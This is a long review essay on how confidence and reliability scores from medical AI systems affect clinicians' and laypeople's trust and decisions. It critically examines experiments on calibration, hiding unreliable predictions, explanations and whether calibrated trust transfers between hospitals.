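Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They tested no experts and gave participants no feedback on individual answers, so nobody could learn to discount the inflated numbers. Doctors who later see the true diagnoses might well learn to discount them. A betting experiment has examined how confident errors affect trust over time.

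Some evidence also supports understating confidence, though for a different purpose. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with a model that was 94% accurate, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

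Only the first group became better calibrated. Its calibration error, where zero is perfect, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041 because participants gave fewer extreme probabilities. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The cautious display made people less confident, but the experiment did not test whether it also helped them decide when to follow the AI.

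### Fit with the user's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even a perfectly calibrated score can fail to help a rational person make good yes-or-no decisions. They assume that a rational person who would treat a patient at given levels of their own and the AI's confidence would also treat if either level were higher.

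In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a doctor and an AI system each assess 400 patients for a tumour. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of a tumour is above 60%. The table shows how many patients in each group of 100 have a tumour.

| | AI's risk estimate: 0.4 | AI's risk estimate: 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks a tumour unlikely | 10 | 65 |
| Doctor thinks a tumour likely | 70 | 55 |
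| Both groups together | 80 of 200 | 120 of 200 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the patients in its first column and 60% in its second have tumours. The doctor's judgement is also informative, since tumours are more common among the patients the doctor suspects of having one. But among patients whom both the doctor and the AI rate as more likely to have a tumour, only 55% have one. That could happen if both misclassify a certain kind of benign cyst as malignant.

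The best policy is to treat the groups with 70 and 65 tumours and leave the group with 55 untreated. A doctor who treats the suspected patients with an AI estimate of 0.4 will naturally also treat those with 0.6, and so can't arrive at that policy. The doctor would have to trust the AI less when its estimate was higher, and nothing on the screen gives a reason to do that.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score "human-aligned" if the true probability never falls when the user's and the AI's confidence both stay the same or rise. To achieve this, they propose multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's score separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the program would show 0.10 or 0.65 to a doctor who thinks a tumour unlikely, and 0.70 or 0.55 to one who thinks it likely. The doctor could then treat every patient with a score above 0.60. But the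 program needs the doctor's opinion before it shows a score, and the developer needs data on many earlier judgements by similar doctors.

The proof shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does or how much it matters. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the theory on 703 people in a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI estimate and could change their guess. The experiment varied how well participants' initial guesses fit the AI's estimates by biasing which cards they saw.

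When participants' first guess was not the best one, groups with a better fit chose the best final guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. This supports the theory, but biasing the cards also changed the evidence people had. A fourth group saw cards biased the same way as the group with the worst fit, but with an AI score adjusted by multicalibration. It did only about two percentage points better than the worst-fit group. This smaller difference is more relevant to a developer, who can adjust the score but not what the doctor knows.

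A good fit may also make a score easier to learn from. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) calculate how much a user loses while learning when to rely on an AI. If users distinguish four levels of their own confidence and the AI shows 100 levels, there are 400 combinations to learn about. With a perfect fit, a user needs to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence. Ignoring constant factors, the total loss over *T* decisions grows at least as fast as √(400*T*) in the worst case without a perfect fit, but no faster than √(4*T* log *T*) with one, if the user follows a suitable method. The calculation assumes that users find out the right answer after every decision, which doctors often don't.

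People consider their own confidence when deciding whether to follow an AI's advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each one-point rise in participants' confidence in their own answer cut the odds that they would adopt conflicting advice by about 42%. This is sensible if their confidence is well founded, but participants who were right about half the time after seeing the AI's answer would have done better to follow it more often, since they had been told it was right about 76% of the time.

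The user's confidence may also change. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) tested whether it moves towards the confidence the AI displays. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, it did, and this worsened calibration for the majority, who were already overconfident. A score fitted to doctors' earlier confidence could therefore fit them less well after they have used it for some time.

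### Which signs of reliability people track

Nearly all these experiments showed people a single confidence score, but a medical program may show several cues at once. In the preregistered study *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain 15 images of skin lesions each. Every image came with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which measured how closely the case resembled the model's training data. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

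The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the model's performance, including its overall accuracy and the share of correct predictions among the 15 cases each participant saw. Average trust was 70 out of 100, closest to this experienced accuracy. That might mean participants had noticed how accurate the predictions they saw were, but Ventura and colleagues say the match could be due to chance. The statistical models for experienced accuracy explained no more of the variation in ratings than those for other measures.

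The set of images people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust ratings were from the performance measures, and what the researchers had told them beforehand explained about 3% more. The 31% overstates how much the images affected trust, because the distance from actual accuracy would vary between easy and hard sets even if everyone gave every prediction a rating of 70. The set of images explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

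Trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants were never told the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from except the cues. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost interchangeable, with correlations of at least 0.87.

One group learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction. This group rated the predictions about six points higher than the group given the least information. Telling people about a weakness therefore doesn't necessarily make them more cautious. The study measured attitudes rather than decisions, and its main analysis did not isolate the effect of the reliability score, so it can't show whether participants used that score correctly.

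People seem to take accuracy into account when they can observe it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence affected whether people thought a prediction was correct, but the accuracy they had observed more strongly affected whether they accepted it.

### Numbers, words and categories

Fregosi and colleagues used the words high, medium and low because people disagree about what a percentage means. Some studies have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. But categories remove information that a user may need to decide whether to check a prediction.

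Percentages keep this information, but people may not know what the percentages refer to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence displays. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

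Zhang and colleagues' phrase, "correct N times out of 10" on similar individuals, avoids some of this confusion because it makes clear what is being counted. It leaves out how the developer decided which individuals were similar, and it didn't improve decisions in their experiment.

Warren and colleagues compared several ways of indicating confidence or sources in an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The experiment included confidence labels, percentages, bubbles and labels for sources, as well as an answer with no indicator. Confidence and source indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and people were sceptical of medical answers whatever the format.

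More detailed uncertainty displays are not always better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual pieces of text made people agree with a language model more often, without a matching improvement in their ability to find errors. Showing uncertainty for the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers. When uncertainty was shown for the relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, and they seemed to treat the display as a substitute for checking.

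*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedged language made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate, so hedging appears to lower reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike.

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the effects of all the indicators disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Doctors may wait weeks for a diagnosis, or never get one, so they have to rely on the indicator for much longer than these participants did.

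## Studies with doctors and nurses

Doctors often know things an AI system doesn't, such as how ill a patient looks or what the last scan showed, so a reliability score could help them more than it helped members of the public. But they may have firmer habits and be less willing to consider another number on the screen.

### Hiding unreliable predictions

The strongest experiment with clinicians tested selective prediction, which doesn't require the doctor to interpret a score. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) was a preregistered study that recruited 259 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in nine US states, nearly all of whom treated hospital patients.

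The clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them. For each patient, the clinician rated how likely each cause was and chose treatments. An AI model also scored each cause, from 0 to 100, based on the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics.

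Each clinician saw nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw only the predictions that the researchers treated as reliable, and read "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by hand, because they wanted to test the effect of hiding predictions rather than the quality of a particular reliability check. The model was right 10% of the time on average on the 28 predictions they hid, compared with 91% on the other 107.

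The table shows how clinicians did on the 28 bad predictions.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False positives, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, when it was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by ten percentage points when they saw the bad predictions, and hiding those predictions recovered eight of the ten points. Accuracy fell by 21 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by six among physicians, although the study was too small to test that difference.

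Hiding the predictions did not reduce missed diagnoses, however. They were 18% more common than with no AI (46% against 39%), though this difference could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35%, which was statistically significant. This result suggests that doctors treat a withheld case differently than they would if the AI didn't exist, contrary to what simulations of selective prediction usually assume.

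Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations. Clinicians may have read the lack of an AI prediction for heart failure as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message. Karraz and Shahin raise a similar worry about doctors who treat a missing alert as reassurance. The causes the AI did score may also have come to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated cases with a hidden prediction as slightly harder, which may have led them to second-guess themselves.

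Everyone saw the patients without AI first, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the difference from that baseline. The comparison between the two AI groups is more dependable because both had the same order. Among 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, hiding the bad predictions would lead to 22 fewer false diagnoses and two more missed ones than showing them. That is better overall unless a missed diagnosis is more than 11 times as bad as a false one. Compared with no AI, hiding them would lead to six fewer false diagnoses and seven more missed ones, which is worse overall if missing pneumonia is worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics.

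A real reliability check would also reject many good predictions, as Nicora and colleagues' check did for intensive care patients. If withholding a prediction makes clinicians miss treatments, withholding these good predictions would also cause harm.

### Using a score to assign radiologists

A hospital can also use a score to decide how much human attention a case gets. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomised about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and the score helped determine whether one radiologist or two read it.

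Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

This trial is much better evidence than an online experiment, because it followed real patients and counted cancers that showed up later. But its score measured cancer risk, not reliability. Suppose the AI gives a low risk score to a mammogram unlike anything in its training data, and a high one to a mammogram with a textbook tumour. Two radiologists would read the second mammogram under the risk score, but the first under a reliability score. The trial supports assigning radiologists by risk, but it doesn't show whether radiologists rely on the AI more wisely when they see a reliability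 score.

### Showing clinicians the score

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians assessed outlines that an AI system had drawn on MRI scans of the spine, with and without a display of the AI's uncertainty. Across 270 assessments, the display raised average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust among resident physicians, who are still in training, rose from 2.8 to 3.7.

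If the display calibrated trust as advocates hope, trust would rise for good outlines and fall for bad ones, so average trust could rise or fall. The time saved is also ambiguous, since the physicians may have gone straight to the doubtful parts of an outline or may have checked less because the display reassured them.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) looked at high and low scores separately in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They recruited 28 American clinicians who work with breast cancer, about 60% of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI that was 81% accurate. The AI initially showed only its classification. In later rounds it also showed its probability for each category, and then the suspected location of the tumour.

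When clinicians saw that the AI's top probability was below 90%, their trust was 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than when they saw no probability. Their agreement with the AI was 0.19 points lower, and they took longer to make the diagnosis. When the probability was 90% or more, trust and agreement were about 0.1 points higher, which could be due to chance. The data support the conclusion that low scores made clinicians a little more cautious, but not the abstract's claim that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

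Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores led to over-reliance and lowered accuracy, but their figures don't fit together. They report a significant drop of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). For both to be right, the first estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the second, while the two estimates for trust are about equally precise. The figures would make sense if the two drops were swapped, which would make the significant drop 8.7 points with high confidence, or if the two p-values were swapped, which would make it 8.7 points with low confidence. In the second case, the simplest explanation for the drop is that the AI was wrong more often on the low-confidence images.

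Every clinician also did the rounds in the same order. Clinicians who saw probabilities had therefore already practised on earlier images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scores from that of practice.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), Wang, Duell and colleagues showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. Three predictions were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses (40%) to the six wrong predictions. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores aren't enough to prevent over-reliance.

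The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Half of the 30 responses were to wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where the score was misleading. An expert who trusted the score would agree with those predictions and reject the ones with high uncertainty. If most of the 12 agreements were with low-uncertainty predictions, the experts were using the score sensibly and the errors came from the score. The study also had no group without scores, so the experts might have agreed with even more wrong predictions without them. The study does show that experts can accept a confident error, as participants did in the logic puzzle study by Fregosi and colleagues.

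Wrong AI advice causes similar problems for pathologists. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance can lead to clinically important errors and that young pathologists are the most vulnerable. It recommends adding confidence measures, but notes that it would take a dedicated, long-term study to find out how these measures affect pathologists' training.

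### Asking doctors to judge the AI

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried to calibrate trust without a score. Twenty physicians at a Japanese university hospital read 20 written cases. Each case came with a medical history and a list of ten possible diagnoses, both from AI Monshin, a program that questions patients on a tablet. The physicians had three minutes to write up to three diagnoses of their own. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's list included the correct diagnosis in exactly half of them.

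For the intervention, ten of the physicians had to consider whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list and answer yes or no. The other ten did the same cases without the question. Neither group received any information about how reliable the list was.

The physicians who answered the question were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. The difference could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a benefit of about four percentage points from answering the question to a harm of about 13. The researchers had designed the study to detect a benefit of 15 points, which this interval makes very unlikely.

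The physicians judged the AI's list correctly 61.5% of the time. The table shows why the figure wasn't higher.

| | Diagnosis on the list | Diagnosis not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physician said yes | 87 | 64 |
| Physician said no | 13 | 36 |

They said yes three-quarters of the time, so they recognised most of the good lists but only about a third of the bad ones. They also tended to overestimate the AI's accuracy. Their typical guess was 72.5%, compared with 45% in the group without the question. The true figure for these cases was 50%. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance, but there is no sign that the question made anyone more sceptical.

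Physicians' own diagnoses were right 54.5% of the time when they judged the list correctly and 20.8% of the time when they judged it wrongly. The gap remained after Sakamoto and colleagues adjusted for the physician's sex and experience and for how common and typical the disease was. But they didn't adjust for whether the correct diagnosis was on the list, which is enough to explain the gap, so the result isn't strong evidence that calibrated trust improves diagnosis.

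The correct diagnosis was on the list in 87 of the 123 cases where physicians judged the list correctly (71%), but in only 13 of the 77 where they judged it wrongly (17%). Physicians can copy the right diagnosis from a list only if it is there. If they were right in 73% of cases with the diagnosis on the list and 10% of the others, regardless of how they had judged the list, they would be right in about 67 of the 123 cases (0.73 × 87 + 0.10 × 36) and about 16 of the 77 (0.73 × 13 + 0.10 × 64). The study found these same numbers, so calibration may have contributed nothing.

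The causation could also run the other way, from a correct diagnosis to good judgement of the AI. A physician who recognises appendicitis can look for it on the list and will then judge the list correctly.

### Which advice clinicians follow

How much a reliability score could help clinicians depends on how well they already tell good advice from bad. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. The dermatologists classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right.

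In 1,384 cases a dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of them, or 10%. In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist resisted the bad advice in 487, or 86%. (These are the measures of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance that Schemmer and colleagues introduced.)

The advice therefore corrected 139 errors and caused 82. Over about 5,350 decisions, that is a gain of one percentage point, which matches the improvement Küper and colleagues report. If the dermatologists had followed the AI whenever they disagreed with it, they would have gained 15 points.

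When the dermatologists disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 14% of the cases in which it was wrong and 10% of those in which it was right. They rejected nearly all advice, so the 86% doesn't show that they were good at spotting bad advice. Küper and colleagues do report more reliance on correct advice on their overall measure, but the effect is very small. Doctors like these would benefit from a score that simply made them more willing to accept advice, as Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants did from exaggerated confidence. They would benefit more from a score that distinguished good advice from bad, if they believed it.

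*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) found the opposite problem. In this pilot study, 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short fictional cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong.

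Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones (112 of 680). Those 112 rejections include 26 cases in which the participant gave no answer, most likely because time ran out. Without these cases, the rejection rate falls to 13%. Participants had some ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, since they accepted the correct advice much more often. Before learning the right answer, they also rated their trust in wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale, but they often accepted those recommendations anyway.

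The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their professional licences. The AI was also wrong more than half the time, an error rate a hospital would be unlikely to accept. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often nurses accept bad advice at work. It is better evidence that a trust rating can move in the right direction while many decisions stay wrong.

Radiologists can be just as easy to mislead. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Hall's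 *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) summarises a more recent study that used 60 mammograms. Where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it.

Timing may explain part of the difference between these studies. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Choudhury and colleagues' participants saw the case and the recommendation together and did not have to make their own diagnosis. A hospital could ask clinicians for an independent answer before showing them the advice, without needing a reliability score, although this would take time.

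### Scores compared with explanations

Cabitza and Parimbelli argue that doctors need reliability cues more than explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared the two in 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians.

The members of the public each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with an AI that was right on ten. One group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, a second saw a heat map, a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction, and a fourth read an explanation written by a large language model. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

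| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People did best overall with the written explanation, but they don't seem to have become better at recognising the AI's errors. The gain from right predictions and the loss from wrong ones grow at about the same rate down the table, as would happen if richer explanations simply made people follow the AI more. Following it more helped overall because the AI was right 83% of the time. If the effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, people would do worse with the written explanation than with the confidence display once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

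Written explanations were persuasive even when poor. When the AI was right and dermatologists had rated the explanation low-quality, people still gained more from written ones than from heat maps or similar images. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

The physicians had a harder task. They looked at 12 images of skin conditions and entered up to three diagnoses for each, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Their first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases without the AI, and this rose by 21.5 points on average when they used it. The group that saw only the prediction and its confidence improved most, by about 26 points. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even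 with a convincing explanation. Medical students who did the same task deferred more to the AI's errors.

Columbia DBMI calls expertise a "firewall", but this result is weaker than it sounds. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaces their own wrong diagnosis with a wrong one from the AI, they have followed bad advice, but their accuracy stays the same. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. Some evidence suggests that they were vulnerable, since they deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, especially if it came with a written explanation.

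The physicians also left much of the good advice unused. With the AI's help, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 33% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%. They seem to have often added the AI's suggestion to their list without ranking it first, which is a reasonable way to treat advice of unknown quality.

The study partly supports Cabitza and Parimbelli, since explanations increased over-reliance among the public and physicians did best when the prediction came with only a confidence score. But no group saw the prediction by itself, so the study can't show what the confidence score added. It also didn't test the kind of reference cases Cabitza and Parimbelli have in mind. The similar images always had the same diagnosis as the AI's prediction, so they could only make the prediction look more convincing. A doctor who saw that three of the five most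 similar lesions had turned out to be harmless would have a reason to doubt a prediction of melanoma.

A study of chest images found the same double effect among clinical readers. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that Song and colleagues had ten readers evaluate 100 cases with suggestions from language models. Better explanations cut the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21% but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. Readers also made better use of suggestions when the model was more confident. Confident suggestions are probably right more often and therefore safer to accept, so readers weren't necessarily responding to the confidence itself.

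Other studies found that explanations helped specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to different explanation formats. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, which summarises the results, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

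Scores and explanations can also work together. Wang and colleagues' method shows which part of the input makes the model uncertain. In one of their examples, a model wrongly predicts lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, and the method attributes much of the model's uncertainty to the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said the entry wasn't enough without knowing how much the man smoked. A score alone would have given the oncologist a reason to be careful, and the explanation also helped identify a question to ask the patient.

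After the five blood-cell experts had seen the scores, Wang and colleagues showed them explanations of this kind. The experts tended to become more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the results were mixed. In four responses, the expert became more confident in the error and said that the model's uncertainty matched their own. An explanation of uncertainty can therefore make a wrong prediction more credible, because a model seems competent when it is uncertain about the same things as the expert.

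### What the small samples can show

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists by 60 percentage points, an effect so large that even a small sample is enough to rule out chance. It is fairly safe to conclude that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, including experienced ones.

Sakamoto and colleagues calculated that they needed nine physicians in each group to detect a 15-point gain in accuracy. The benefit of a reliability score is likely to be much smaller. In the experiments with members of the public, good scores usually improved accuracy by a few percentage points, if at all. With the same assumptions, detecting a five-point gain would take about 64 physicians in each group. The three studies that examined how seeing a score affected clinicians had at most 28 participants each, so they could easily have missed a benefit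 that would matter in a hospital.

Collecting more responses from each person improves precision only up to a point. If 30 different experts had given one response each, 12 agreements would be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 25% to 58%. The uncertainty is larger here because the 30 responses came from five experts looking at the same six cells. One unusually trusting expert or one misleading cell could have changed the result considerably.

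*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and other health workers using AI. Fifty-seven of them measured trust, and 41 of those relied on participants' own reports. Few examined whether trust was calibrated. The review also found that explanations and displays of uncertainty often improved accuracy but sometimes led to over-reliance. It counted the two together, so its results don't show the effect of each.

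A convincing test would randomly assign doctors to two groups, give both groups the same predictions, show the reliability score to only one, and record each doctor's decision before and after seeing the AI's output. A test with 128 doctors, about half as many clinicians as Jabbour and colleagues recruited, could detect a five-point gain.

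## What it would mean for calibrated trust to transfer

After a year with the tumour classifier, the doctor accepts most predictions scored 0.9 and looks again at those scored 0.7. Whether this learning transfers to the hospital's new program for skin lesions depends on what "transfer" means.

Research on websites uses "transfer" narrowly. *Effects of Web-Based Groupings on Trust Transfer* (Stewart and Malaga, 2003) defines trust transfer as an effect of people's trust in one target, such as a well-known company, on their trust in another they associate with it. By this definition, trust transfers if the doctor expects the skin program to be accurate because the tumour classifier was. Trust would transfer just as much if the skin program were useless, so this kind of transfer doesn't make trust calibrated.

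### Four things that can carry over

Someone who claims that calibrated trust transfers could mean any of the following:

1. The level of trust carries over. The doctor expects the skin program to be about as accurate as the classifier.
2. The learned link between score and reliance carries over. The doctor accepts a 0.9 and looks again at a 0.7, as before.
3. A general habit carries over. The doctor consults whatever score there is and checks doubtful predictions.
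4. The score stays valid. Predictions scored 0.7 by the skin program are right as often as those scored 0.7 by the classifier.

An experiment by Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, helps to separate the level from the link. They showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence could help, and participants had 50 rounds to work out what it meant. Some had an overconfident AI and others an underconfident one. Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with the equation

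ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)),

where *c* is the displayed confidence and *v* is how often the person expects such answers to be right. Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers that expectation at every level of confidence. Sensitivity, *w*, determines how strongly it responds to the confidence.

At a displayed confidence of 50%, the last term is zero and only baseline trust matters. Going by the average estimates, people at first expected such answers to be right about 65% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 13% for people with the overconfident AI and risen to 92% for those with the underconfident one. Both groups had learned well and guessed correctly almost 90% of the time. Li and Steyvers did not test a swap, but if the groups had traded AIs, each would have badly misread its new AI's scores, at least at first.

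The link between score and trust can also carry over when the overall level of trust doesn't. Suppose the classifier gives 80% of its predictions a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.6, while the skin program gives only 20% a 0.9. A doctor who takes both programs' scores at face value will expect the classifier to be right 84% of the time and the skin program 66%. The level carries over without the link if the skin program shows a coloured bar and a doctor who has come to like medical software accepts nearly all its predictions, whatever the colour.

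A doctor might also assume nothing about the new program, ask the vendor what the score measures, and compare the first 50 results with biopsies. In that case, only the habit of checking scores has carried over. A score can also stay valid in a clinic whose dermatologists have never used one and ignore it. The dangerous case is when a doctor carries over a learned link between score and trust, but the score's meaning has changed. The doctor then acts on the wrong number with a confidence that experience seems to justify.

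### When the link should carry over

A doctor is justified in reading scores the same way in two domains if a given score implies the same chance of being correct in both:

P(correct | score = *s*, domain A) = P(correct | score = *s*, domain B) for every score *s* that occurs in both.

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) states the equivalent condition for predicted risks. In its example, patients with a predicted probability of illness of 0.9 are ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% of the time in another. If each hospital contributed the same number of such patients, the pooled rate would be 90%, and a developer who looked only at the pooled data would find nothing wrong. But a doctor who moved from the second hospital to the first would see 15% of these predictions turn out wrong instead of 5%. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain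 Temperature Scaling* (2022) therefore measures calibration error separately in each hospital.

Calibrated trust can transfer even if the score itself is miscalibrated. If predictions scored 0.9 are right 80% of the time in two hospitals, a doctor who has learned to discount the score in one can discount it by the same amount in the other. Wald and colleagues prove that when a score has the same meaning in several domains, a single correction can calibrate it in all of them.

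The condition is more likely to hold if the model relies on predictors of disease that mean the same thing everywhere. A second hospital may have more smokers, but smoking raises the risk of lung cancer in both places. A model that uses smoking history properly will rate more patients there as high-risk, but the rating will still mean the same thing. Marks that technicians put on X-rays, however, may be associated with cancer in one hospital and not in another.

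Wald and colleagues prove that a simple linear model doesn't use any such unstable features if it is calibrated in more than twice as many hospitals as there are unstable features. Ten unstable features would require at least 21 hospitals. The proof also assumes that the model's inputs capture every relevant difference between the hospitals. Good calibration in one or two hospitals is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in the next, unless the next hospital's patients are a mixture of the earlier hospitals' patients.

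Even when the condition holds, the doctor shouldn't always act on a score in the same way. The more serious an error would be relative to the burden of checking, the higher the score should be before the doctor accepts a prediction unchecked. The doctor can carry over to a new domain the belief that a score of 0.9 means the prediction is right nine times out of ten, but has to decide again whether that is good enough.

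### Four pairs of domains

When a second hospital installs the same model, its doctors may never have used it. Unless staff move between the hospitals, no trust or habit carries over, and the main question is whether the score stays valid. It may not if the hospitals use different imaging devices. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) found that AI performance differed between devices within a single screening programme, although the sample contained few cancers. Detection by radiologists working without AI also varied between devices, so differences in image quality may have affected both the radiologists and the AI. The disease may also be rarer in the second hospital, which would lower the model's positive predictive value.

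A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) wanted proof that AI works safely "in our patients and in our hospital" before fully trusting it. It is reasonable to ask the same of a reliability score, though results from elsewhere are still some evidence.

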